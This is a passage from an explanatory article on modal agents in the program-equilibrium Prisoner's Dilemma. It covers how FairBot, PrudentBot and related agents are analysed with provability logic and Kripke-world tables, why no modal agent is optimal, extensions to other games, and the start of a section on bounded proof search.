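PrudentBot is Barasz and colleagues' preferred improvement on FairBot. The second half of its formula means that PA+1 proves the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies that sentence.

The condition on rank ensures that every chain of references from one agent's definition to another's ends at an agent of rank 0, instead of continuing forever. Barasz and colleagues show that φ may also refer to X's own move against Z, or to the simpler agents' moves against Z, and that allowing these references produces no new agents.

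Rank is different from modal depth, the number of boxes nested inside one another, although Arbital's article uses the word "rank" for both. An agent with the formula □□p has modal depth 2, but its rank is 0 because it refers to no other agent.

### Why every pairing has exactly one outcome

Suppose two agents of rank 0 have the formulas φ and χ. Let p be the sentence "the first agent cooperates" and q the sentence "the second agent cooperates". Then p ↔ φ(q) and q ↔ χ(p). Substituting the second equation into the first gives p ↔ φ(χ(p)), where p appears on the right only inside boxes. Two theorems apply to equations of this form, and Barasz and colleagues take both from Per Lindström's 1996 survey of provability logic.

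The *fixed-point theorem* guarantees a solution. If every p in the formula φ(p) lies inside a box, then there is a formula ψ that does not contain p and for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). The diagonal lemma already supplied sentences that satisfy such equations, but those sentences refer to themselves, and it can be hard to tell whether they are true. The fixed-point theorem supplies a solution with no self-reference left in it. Some examples:

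| Equation | Solution |
|---|---|
| p ↔ □p (Henkin's sentence) | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p (Gödel's sentence) | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) (Löb's sentence) | □q → q |

The second line shows that Gödel's "I am not provable" is equivalent to "PA is consistent". The last line shows that Löb's sentence for P is equivalent to □P → P, the assumption of Löb's theorem.

By the *uniqueness theorem*, if PA proves that two sentences each satisfy the equation, then PA also proves that they are equivalent. The formula found in GL satisfies the equation, and so does the sentence "the first program cooperates", because of the way the programs work. The two must therefore be equivalent.

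Neither theorem covers the rule "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate", because its equation, p ↔ q, has no box. That equation has two solutions. The rule "I cooperate if and only if you defect" has no solution when the program plays its own copy. But if the program cooperates when PA *proves* that its opponent defects, the equation becomes p ↔ □¬p, whose only solution is □⊥. This is false if PA is consistent, so both copies defect.

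In a match between modal agents, p is the only variable, so the solution consists only of ⊤, ⊥, boxes and connectives, as □⊥ does. The remaining steps are to find the solution and check whether it is true.

### Filling in the table

Lindström's theorem comes with a construction, but a quicker way to compute the outcome of a match uses the "possible worlds" that the philosopher Saul Kripke introduced into modal logic. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum tutorial, compares these worlds to the rows of a truth table. The rows are independent in ordinary logic, but in modal logic the truth of □P in one row depends on the truth of P in certain other rows.

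For a match between modal agents, the worlds can form a single line, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P is true at a world if P is true at every lower world. P need not be true at the world itself, because □P does not in general imply P. The following steps compute what the two agents do.

1. Write down the equation for each program's move. Make a column for each move and for each formula that begins with a box, including those inside other boxes.
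2. At world 0, mark every boxed formula true. There are no lower worlds, so none of them can contain a counterexample. This applies even to □⊥.
3. Use the equations to work out the moves at world 0.
4. Go up one world. Mark a boxed formula □P true if P is true at every world below, and false otherwise. Then work out the moves again.
5. Repeat step 4 until a row is the same as the row before it in every column. The moves in that row are the moves that the programs actually make.

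If an agent's formula refers to simpler agents, the table needs extra columns for the opponent's matches against them. To find out how PrudentBot treats FairBot, for example, one must also work out how FairBot treats DefectBot. Rank falls with each reference, so the list of extra matches is finite.

The agents' formulas are fully modalized, so the moves at a world depend only on the boxed formulas, which in turn depend only on the rows below. Each row can therefore be filled in only one way, which also shows why a match has exactly one outcome. The equation p ↔ q, by contrast, allows two ways to fill in every row, because nothing in it depends on the rows below.

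The table also eventually stops changing. A boxed formula □P starts out true and stays true until the first world above one where P is false. From there on □P is false, because that world is still below. Each boxed column can therefore change at most once, so a table with b boxed columns must repeat a row within its first b + 2 rows. After that, the same calculation gives the same result at every higher world.

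The moves can repeat before they settle. For example, an agent might cooperate if and only if □□⊥ is true, whatever its opponent does. The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, so □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. The agent's moves are therefore C, C, D, D and so on, and stopping after two Cs would give the wrong answer. The column for □⊥ still changes between worlds 0 and 1, which shows that the calculation isn't finished.

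In this table, Löb's theorem becomes an ordinary induction. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at some world, so □A → A is true at every lower world. At world 0, □A is automatically true, so A is true. That makes □A true at world 1, so A is true there too, and so on through all the lower worlds. Since A is true at every lower world, □A is true at the original world. Therefore □(□A → A) → □A is true at every world, which is axiom 3 of GL.

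### Three matches

In the match between two FairBots, the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

| World | □q | □p | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |
| 2 | true | true | C | C |

At world 0 both boxes are true, so both programs cooperate. At world 1 both boxes are true because both programs cooperated at world 0, so they cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every later world, so both sentences are equivalent to ⊤ and each player earns 3. The table gives the same result as the earlier proofs but doesn't require constructing Löb's sentence.

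Against CooperateBot, FairBot's equation is still p ↔ □q, but now q ↔ ⊤.

| World | □q | FairBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | C | C |
| 2 | true | C | C |

CooperateBot cooperates at every world, so □q never becomes false, and FairBot cooperates too.

Against DefectBot, q ↔ ⊥, so FairBot cooperates if and only if □⊥ is true.

| World | □⊥ | FairBot | DefectBot |
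|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at world 0 and defects from world 1 on. The rows for worlds 1 and 2 are the same, so FairBot's actual move is D and each player earns 1.

Because of the odd C in the top row, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, although this seems obvious. The statement that FairBot defects here is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves the defection immediately. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a different version of FairBot. In the discussion below the post, the tutorial's author admits to having missed the same point, and was surprised that proving this version defects against DefectBot required assuming consistency.

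### What the low worlds mean

Stacked boxes show what distinguishes one world from the next.

| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ | What is true there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | PA is inconsistent |
| 1 | false | true | true | PA is consistent, but PA+1 is not |
| 2 | false | false | true | PA+1 is consistent, but PA+2 is not |

PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+3 and later systems are defined the same way. The formula □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency. If it does, PA+1 is inconsistent, because it includes the axiom that PA is consistent.

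If PA is sound, every system in the series is consistent, but at each numbered world some system is inconsistent, so none of these worlds describes the actual natural numbers. The low worlds still matter because PA cannot exclude them. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot exclude world 0. PA+1 excludes world 0 but not world 1, and PA+2 excludes both but not world 2. A finished table therefore shows what each system proves about a match. PA proves the sentences that are true in every row, PA+1 those true from world 1 upwards, and PA+2 those true from world 2 upwards.

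At world 0 everything is provable, including the false sentence that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot's search succeeds there. World 0 also explains how player Y could exploit the FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA). In GL, Y's formula is □⊥, which is true only at world 0. PA+¬Con(PA) proves a formula like this one exactly when it is true at world 0, so this FairBot relies on the one row where Y cooperates.

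The settled value gives the real move for the following reason. Suppose a program cooperates at every world from N on, and let A be the sentence that it cooperates. Write □ᴺ⊥ for ⊥ with N boxes in front. This formula is false from world N on and true at every world below. The formula

¬□ᴺ⊥ → A

is therefore true at every world: below N its first half is false, and from N on its second half is true. By a standard result, GL proves every formula without letters that is true at all the numbered worlds, so PA proves this implication. The implication's first half says that one of the systems in the series is consistent, or, if N is 0, is trivially true once the implication is replaced by A itself. If PA is sound, this first half is true, and so is A. The program really does cooperate. The same argument with ¬A covers a program that defects from some world on.

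In announcing their results on LessWrong, Barasz and colleagues said they interpret outcomes in the model where PA is consistent, PA+1 is consistent, and so on up. One can picture real arithmetic as one more world above all the numbered ones. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the worlds more psychologically, as levels of quotation. The highest is reality, the next is one player's model of the other, and below that, inside this model, is the other's model of the first player. This helps readers remember that each box leads downwards, though the table above gives the exact meaning of the rows.

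### A match that takes longer to settle

In the three matches so far, both agents' actions settle by world 1. A match in Arbital's article takes longer. It pits FairBot against an agent, here called N, that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If a means that N cooperates and b means that FairBot cooperates, the equations are a ↔ ¬□b and b ↔ □a.

| World | □b | □a | N | FairBot |
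|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | D | C |
| 1 | true | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | C | D |
| 3 | false | false | C | D |

At world 0 everything is provable, so FairBot cooperates, and N defects because it finds a proof that FairBot cooperates. N's defection makes □a false from world 1 on, so FairBot defects from then on. FairBot's defection at world 1 makes □b false from world 2 on, so N switches to cooperating. N ends up cooperating while FairBot defects, so N gets 0 and FairBot gets 5.

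FairBot defects here even though its opponent cooperates. FairBot's rule requires a proof in PA, but the sentence a is false at worlds 0 and 1, so neither PA nor PA+1 proves it. PA+2 is the first system in the series that does. An unexploitable program can therefore exploit others without being instructed to, because it cannot prove that they cooperate.

The solution for a is ¬□□⊥, which means that PA+1 is consistent. Arbital reaches an equivalent formula but mistakenly calls it false, when it is true if PA is sound. Such mistakes are easy to make when manipulating nested boxes directly, and a four-row table avoids them.

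### Agents that respond only to behaviour

A modal agent's move depends on its opponent's code only through the behaviour that code produces. Barasz and colleagues call two programs Y and Z *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that Y cooperates with that opponent if and only if Z does. They prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent programs.

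FairBot, for example, is a modal agent that cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Because Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot if and only if Z does. A proof that one of them cooperates can therefore be extended to a proof that the other does, so FairBot finds both proofs or neither and makes the same move against Y and Z. The general proof applies this argument to every slot in an agent's formula. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA also proves that the agent's two moves are the same.

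CliqueBot fails this test, so it is not a modal agent. As a formula of arithmetic, CliqueBot is the statement that its opponent's code number equals CliqueBot's own. Adding "and 0 = 0" to the end of the formula, without changing the number it mentions, produces a variant that cooperates with exactly the same opponents, and PA can prove this. But the variant has a different code number, so CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the variant. No formula of GL can express CliqueBot's rule, because GL cannot refer to an opponent's text.

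The definition requires PA to *prove* that the two programs behave alike, and it would not be enough for them to follow rules that happen to agree. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* provides an instructive case. It asks which agents of rank 0 are both unexploitable and cooperate with their own copies. With no nested boxes, such an agent can take account of only three facts: whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, whether PA proves that it defects, and whether PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, an unexploitable agent must defect unless PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Only four formulas meet this condition:

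| Formula | Move against its own copy |
|---|---|
| ⊥ | D |
| □⊥ | D |
| □p ∧ ¬□⊥ | D |
| □p | C |

The commenter worked this out with help from the AI model Claude, but it is easy to check. For instance, two copies of the third formula, which looks like a more careful FairBot, always defect against each other. At world 0, □⊥ is true, so both defect. □p is therefore false at world 1 and every later world, so they keep defecting. FairBot is the only agent that qualifies at this level of complexity.

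The agent with the formula □□p cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its own copy because p ↔ □□p makes p true at every world. If PA is sound, □□p is true exactly when □p is, so the agent makes the same move as FairBot against any opponent that treats them alike. But PA cannot prove that □□p implies □p for every p, and some opponents do treat them differently. Against DefectBot, FairBot's column is C, D, D and the □□p agent's is C, C, D. Both actually defect, but PA+1 proves this only of FairBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against the □□p agent. The difference in the second row therefore affects a real match, even though that row describes no real arithmetic.

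### Software and machine-checked proofs

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, automated this procedure in a program that takes the formulas of two modal agents and returns their moves. The group used it to check its results. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes it as a Haskell program based on Kripke's worlds and fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents. The agents themselves would need unlimited proof searches to choose their moves, but the program never looks for a proof in PA and only has to fill in rows until one repeats.

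A program of this kind gives the result of one match at a time, and its user has to trust both the code and the theory behind it. A. M. Berns has since made the theory easier to trust with ModalAgents, part of a 2026 library called *Formalized Agent Foundations*, which is written in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to Duclaux and colleagues, ModalAgents formalises the modal agents of the 2014 paper with unlimited provability. It doesn't measure proof lengths, which their own Lean formalisation does, and it has no evaluator for running programs against each other.

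## PrudentBot, and why no modal agent is best

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 3, but it could have earned 5 by defecting, because CooperateBot always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. They then looked for a sense in which some modal agent might be the best possible.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

FairBot may not be making a mistake here, since cooperating with a program that always cooperates looks decent. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection and reply that it comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person. In their example, someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses almost never do this. The payoffs form a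 Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as a CooperateBot, and "cooperating" with it would mean going out and infecting people in return for the virus not mutating, which nobody feels obliged to do.

They admit that the example is facetious, but they think the point is general. Many things, from viruses to governments, behave as if they had goals, and almost any of them can take the role of CooperateBot in a suitably chosen dilemma. They say their verdict would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because one might well negotiate with such a virus. It would also change for someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends, because her payoffs would be different and she would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

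A commenter on *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post about an agent that also exploits CooperateBot, worries that such designs have "gone too far with defecting against people who obviously cooperate".

Barasz and colleagues seem to be right for a single match with the payoffs as stated. CooperateBot's move is fixed, so the dominance argument fully applies, and the payoffs already include any reluctance to exploit it. The objection is stronger when other programs are present, because they can read the exploiter's code and respond to how it treats CooperateBot.

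### PrudentBot's matches

PrudentBot adds a second condition to FairBot's rule:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The second condition uses DefectBot to test whether the opponent's cooperation depends on anything. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. In modal terms, the rule is □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where p means that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and q means that it cooperates with DefectBot.

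If the opponent is DefectBot, p and q are both ⊥. The second half of the formula is then true at every world, which leaves □⊥. If the opponent is CooperateBot, p and q are both ⊤, so the first half is always true and the second half becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). Since ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, the whole formula reduces to □□⊥.

| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | PrudentBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
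|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | D |
| 3 | false | false | D | D |

PrudentBot defects against both. PA+1 proves the first defection, but only PA+2 proves the second.

FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥. Against FairBot, the second half of PrudentBot's formula is therefore □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true. This leaves □p, which is FairBot's rule, so the two programs cooperate for the same reason that two FairBots do. By the same reasoning, PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself, because its cooperation with DefectBot is also equivalent to □⊥. PrudentBot always requires □p, so, like FairBot, it is unexploitable if PA is sound.

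The next table gives the moves in every match among the four programs, with the row program's move first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If each of the four programs plays every program once, including a copy of itself, CooperateBot earns 6 points, DefectBot 8, FairBot 10 and PrudentBot 12. PrudentBot outscores FairBot only in the match with CooperateBot. Without CooperateBot, PrudentBot and FairBot would each earn 7.

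### Why the second check uses PA+1

PrudentBot uses two formal systems because, as Barasz and colleagues point out, it could not cooperate with itself if both checks used PA.

PA cannot prove that a search for a proof in PA fails, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because such a search fails. To prove that its own copy defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot therefore needs a system that assumes PA's consistency, and PA+1 is the weakest in the series that does.

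In the PA-only variant, the second half of the formula is □¬q. When the variant plays its own copy, q is equivalent to □⊥, so this half becomes □¬□⊥, which is true only at world 0. The variant therefore defects from world 1 on. It defects against FairBot for the same reason.

It defects against every modal agent because one of the two checks always fails. All boxes are true at world 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. If that move is C, PA cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. If it is D, PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates with the variant.

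Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second check does no harm. According to Barasz and colleagues, a much higher PA+n widens the circle of opponents with which PrudentBot cooperates, and it remains just as safe because the first check still uses PA. (A program with a limited search has no such ladder of systems to climb, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, and can only be given a larger budget.)

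### Doing without the reference to DefectBot

An agent of rank 0 cannot refer to DefectBot, as PrudentBot does. Barasz and colleagues prove that if X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. No rank 0 agent can therefore match PrudentBot, which achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

Let φ be X's formula, so that X cooperates with an opponent if and only if φ holds of the opponent's cooperation with X.

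1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA proves that X(CooperateBot) = C is equivalent to φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Write F for "X(FairBot) = C". PA then proves that F is equivalent to φ(□F).
3. By assumption, PA proves F. It can verify that proof, so it proves □F, and □F is therefore provably equivalent to ⊤.
4. Replacing □F with ⊤ in step 2 makes F equivalent to φ(⊤), which by step 1 is equivalent to X(CooperateBot) = C. PA proves F, so it proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

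The theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with X only when PA proves F. A rank-0 agent can use only facts about what is provable about its opponent's move, and once FairBot's cooperation is provable, those facts are the same for FairBot and CooperateBot.

*Yet More Modal Combat* tries to avoid the reference to DefectBot anyway. The post objects to asking what an opponent would do against some other program, because a real opponent might notice the swap and respond to that instead of playing the game. One commenter replies that this can't happen in the formal model. The proposed agent uses a weak proof system W and a strong one S. It defects if W proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it cooperates if S proves this and defects if not.

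With PA as W and PA+1 as S, the agent's formula is ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p). It defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Against a copy of itself, it defects at world 0 and cooperates at every later world, so each copy earns 3. A commenter noticed that it and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other, as the rank-0 theorem implies.

Giving a FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't seem to help when the searches are unlimited, although the post suggests that a strong enough system would. A FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof, and checking a particular proof is a finite calculation that even a very weak system of arithmetic can verify. So whenever a FairBot cooperates, W proves that it does, and the new agent defects. The new agent can cooperate with its own copy only because the copy's cooperation depends on a search failing, which W can't verify.

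### Is FairBot the only agent of its kind?

*Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, raised a different question about rank 0. It found that several independently proposed rules for conditional cooperation were FairBot's rule in another form, and conjectured that every rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy is equivalent to FairBot.

This holds for agents with no nested boxes, as the earlier count of four formulas showed. The counterexample in the replies is the two-box agent described earlier, whose rule is P ↔ □□Q (P means that the agent cooperates and Q that its opponent does). It cooperates with its own copy, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound, because □□Q is then true only if Q is. The reply also lists FairBot with PA+1 in place of PA and the agents with three or more boxes in front of Q, so there are infinitely many counterexamples.

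PrudentBot defects against the □□Q agent because that agent still cooperates with DefectBot at world 1. That cooperation alone makes PrudentBot's second check fail from world 2 on, as the table of their match shows.

| World | PrudentBot's second check | PrudentBot | □□Q agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | C | C |
| 2 | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | D | C |
| 4 | false | D | D |
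| 5 | false | D | D |

PrudentBot defects at world 2. The □□Q agent's two boxes delay its response by two worlds, so it starts defecting at world 4, and from then on both programs defect and earn 1 each. FairBot and the □□Q agent, by contrast, cooperate at every world and earn 3 each. This is a counterexample to Arbital's claim that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot. PrudentBot would cooperate with the □□Q agent if its second check used PA+2, but it still wouldn't cooperate with the agent that has three boxes.

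### Three obstacles to a best agent

According to Arbital, an ideal player would never cooperate with a defector, would achieve mutual cooperation whenever possible, and would exploit its opponent whenever possible. PrudentBot meets the first condition and partly meets the other two. The best possible agent would do at least as well as every other agent against every opponent.

Barasz and colleagues give a short argument that no program is best among programs in general. For any program X, there is a program that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X earns at most 1 against it, while any other program earns at least 3. They compare this with earlier impossibility results by the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning for machines that can read each other's code. Modal agents don't respond to the text of their opponents, so restricting the field to them rules out this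 kind of opponent, but three other obstacles remain.

The first is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 3 points against it. FairBot's and PrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, so TrollBot's cooperation with either of them is equivalent to □□⊥. TrollBot defects against both, and they earn 1 point each. TrollBot also defects against itself, because its own cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥ too. (Arbital leaves this case as an exercise.) If PA is sound, TrollBot cooperates only with agents that cooperate with DefectBot. But the best reply to DefectBot is to defect, so no agent can do best against both.

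TrollBot is one case of a general result. If two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W, then a third modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. If X cooperates with W and Y defects, the third agent can cooperate with exactly those opponents that PA+n proves cooperate with W, for a large enough n. If X is the one that defects, the third agent can look for proofs of defection instead. So whatever an agent does to earn more in one match, another agent can penalise it in a different match.

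A different problem arises with JustBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*, whose code JustBot contains. By definition, FairBot cooperates with X under the same condition, so the two always make the same move. But JustBot can be exploited by a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, but it defects against JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent programs alike. A standard of optimality that considers only modal opponents therefore can't distinguish an exploitable program from an unexploitable one.

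The last obstacle is a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates with X if and only if

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X cooperates with WaitFairBot).

The first half is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects at all of these worlds, as DefectBot does. The second half means that PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. Above world K, WaitFairBot therefore cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated at every earlier world from K on.

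Take any modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its column in that match settles on D at some world, and we can choose K to be at least that high. The agent's move at world K depends only on the rows below, where WaitFairBot has behaved like DefectBot. So the agent defects at world K, and WaitFairBot never cooperates with it. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) does achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for that K, but a larger K prevents cooperation with this FairBot too. CooperateBot gets 3 against every WaitFairBot, whatever the value of K.

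### Would such opponents arise?

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet. These include agents that ignore predictions about their opponents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that depend on such predictions in a meaningful way, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They say one shouldn't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, though they don't formally define "naturally".

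This is fair about TrollBot, since nobody has an obvious reason to reward cooperation with DefectBot. But judging opponents by how they treat a third party isn't enough to make a program unnatural, because PrudentBot does that too, and with the same third party. The two programs differ in which treatment of DefectBot they reward. Someone who disapproved of exploiting CooperateBot might write a program that cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is equivalent to □□⊥, which PA can't prove, so this program and PrudentBot defect against each other. In a field with enough of these programs, FairBot would earn more than PrudentBot.

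The reply also doesn't mention the WaitFairBot family. Its members are contrived and even defect against their own copies, so few people would submit one. But the □□Q agent is much less strange, and PrudentBot earns less against it than FairBot does. Naturalness is some reason to ignore TrollBot, but it doesn't make PrudentBot the best of the remaining agents.

Barasz and colleagues left finding a suitable notion of optimality as an open problem. A later commenter on Arbital's article concluded that the evidence suggests there isn't a deeply useful one. The commenter had switched to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, because provability logic had turned out to be more restrictive.

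### Games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma

Alex Mennen extended modal agents to arbitrary games in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. An agent's definition has to account for which player it is, since the players may have different options. It also needs a separate formula for each available action, and GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas holds. Otherwise the definition is much the same as for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

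Mennen asked how often these games have a *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all do better by switching together while everyone else stays put. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The modal version has one, for instance when one player submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot. Neither program can be exploited, and no other outcome gives both players more than 3.

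This doesn't generalise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they don't. People solve this game by tossing the coin, which gives each an even chance. But a modal agent's move is fixed by its formula, and Mennen shows that the modal version has no equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random. A strategy called PerseveranceBot plays, at each world, whatever would have beaten its opponent's move at the world below. A modal agent's moves eventually stop changing, so PerseveranceBot ends up winning. PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, but a version that stops adjusting after some number of worlds is, and for any finite list of opponents, a large enough number lets it beat them all. Any random choice among modal agents puts nearly all its probability on some finite list, so the other player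 can win with a probability as close to 1 as she likes.

With more players, coalitions cause a problem that randomising can't remove. In Mennen's example, three pirates must divide ten gold coins. Each proposes a division, and any division proposed by two of them takes effect. If no two proposals match, the coins go overboard. Whatever the three do, some pair could do better by agreeing to split the third pirate's share, so there is no strong equilibrium with or without modal agents. Barasz and colleagues had named a similar three-player division as an open problem.

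Mennen therefore considered a weaker goal, a Nash equilibrium that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. His test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoff for exploiting the opponent is so high that mutual cooperation is no longer the best the players can do together. If the payoff of 5 in the usual table becomes 10, for example, mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, but letting a fair coin decide who exploits whom would give each an average of 5.

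The two players have no shared coin, but modal agents can simulate one with their moves at low worlds. At every world from 1 on, the formula □(□⊥ → q) is true exactly when q is true at world 0, so an agent can use it to detect what its opponent did there. Each player chooses at random between an agent that cooperates at world 0 and one that defects there. From world 1 on, the first player's agent exploits the second's if their moves at world 0 matched, and the second's exploits the first's if they didn't. Each player then gets 10 half the time. Mennen proves that modal agents can coordinate on any joint lottery over outcomes by passing messages in this way. The simple version is not an equilibrium, though, because a player who submits DefectBot gets 10 against one of the opposing agents and 1 against the other, an average of 5.5.

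For his own payoffs, Mennen constructs an equilibrium that achieves the fair lottery, but the players must choose from an infinite sequence of agents of ever higher rank. He also proves that the ranks can't be limited. If they were, then whenever one agent exploited another, a somewhat more complex agent could single out the exploiter and defect against it, while doing as well as before against nearly everything else.

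Mennen then allows the agents themselves to randomise their moves. Every game now has an equilibrium, because each player can submit an agent that plays its part in an equilibrium of the original game. A generalised form of FairBot can often achieve a better outcome. Each agent plays its part in the better outcome if it can prove that the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the old equilibrium. Löb's theorem ensures that the proofs exist. It remained open whether every game has a fully Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and Mennen wasn't sure how to interpret one that required agents of unlimited rank. A commenter on the post considered modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with logical inductors. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* criticises these results more broadly for describing agents crafted for particular games rather than general reasoners that cooperate because of how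 they reason.

### When several outcomes are acceptable

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two conditional cooperators have one obvious outcome to aim at, but many games have several, and the players may disagree about which is best. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but do not say how to solve it.

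Suppose each player names plan A, plan B or neither. If both name A, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 2. If both name B, the payoffs are reversed. In every other case each gets 1. Suppose the first player's program names A if PA proves that its opponent does, and otherwise names neither. The second player's program does the same with B. Each program is a reasonable version of FairBot, but neither finds a proof that its opponent names the same plan, so each player gets 1.

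The first player could write a more flexible program, which looks for agreement on A in PA and, if that fails, for agreement on B in PA+1. The world method shows that this still isn't enough. Everything is provable at world 0, so the flexible program names A there. The second player's program looks in PA for a proof that its opponent names B, so it finds none from world 1 on and gives up. The flexible program gives up one world later. If the second program also looks for its proof in PA+1, world 0 no longer matters, and both programs name B. The programs must therefore agree on both a plan and the system in which they look for agreement on it.

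Even then, the stubborn second player gets 4 and the flexible first player gets 2. A flexible player thus rewards opponents who refuse to compromise, while two stubborn players get only the default payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* approaches the problem by giving each player a set of outcomes that it considers fair. An outcome is either in the set or not, and one participant in the post's discussion saw no way to allow for degrees of fairness.

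*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* instead examines how much players can secure without agreeing on a single outcome. Each player's guaranteed minimum is what they would get from the efficient outcome their opponent likes best. In the example, this would be 2 each rather than 1 if the game also had an outcome worth 2 to both. The post argues that, under its assumptions, a player can modify any strategy they might adopt into one they like at least as well, and that these modifications secure the minimum. It also argues that the bound is tight, because players with certain beliefs have no incentive to use strategies that guarantee more.

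## What changes when proof search is limited

Nobody can run FairBot or PrudentBot as the theory defines them, because an unlimited proof search never ends if no proof exists. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Critch's work on this problem, it acknowledged that some readers had doubted whether all the 2014 results would carry over to finite computations.

The obvious repair is to have the program search only for proofs of at most k characters. There are finitely many strings of that length or shorter, so the search always ends. But provability logic ignores the length of proofs, which now matters. Löb's argument involves adding lines to proofs and verifying proofs inside other proofs, and the resulting proof might not fit into k characters.

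### FairBot with a budget

Critch, Dennis and Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study this version of FairBot under the name DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It is also known as DupocBot:

```
DupocBot(k)(X):
    if some proof of at most k characters
       shows "X(DupocBot(k)) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

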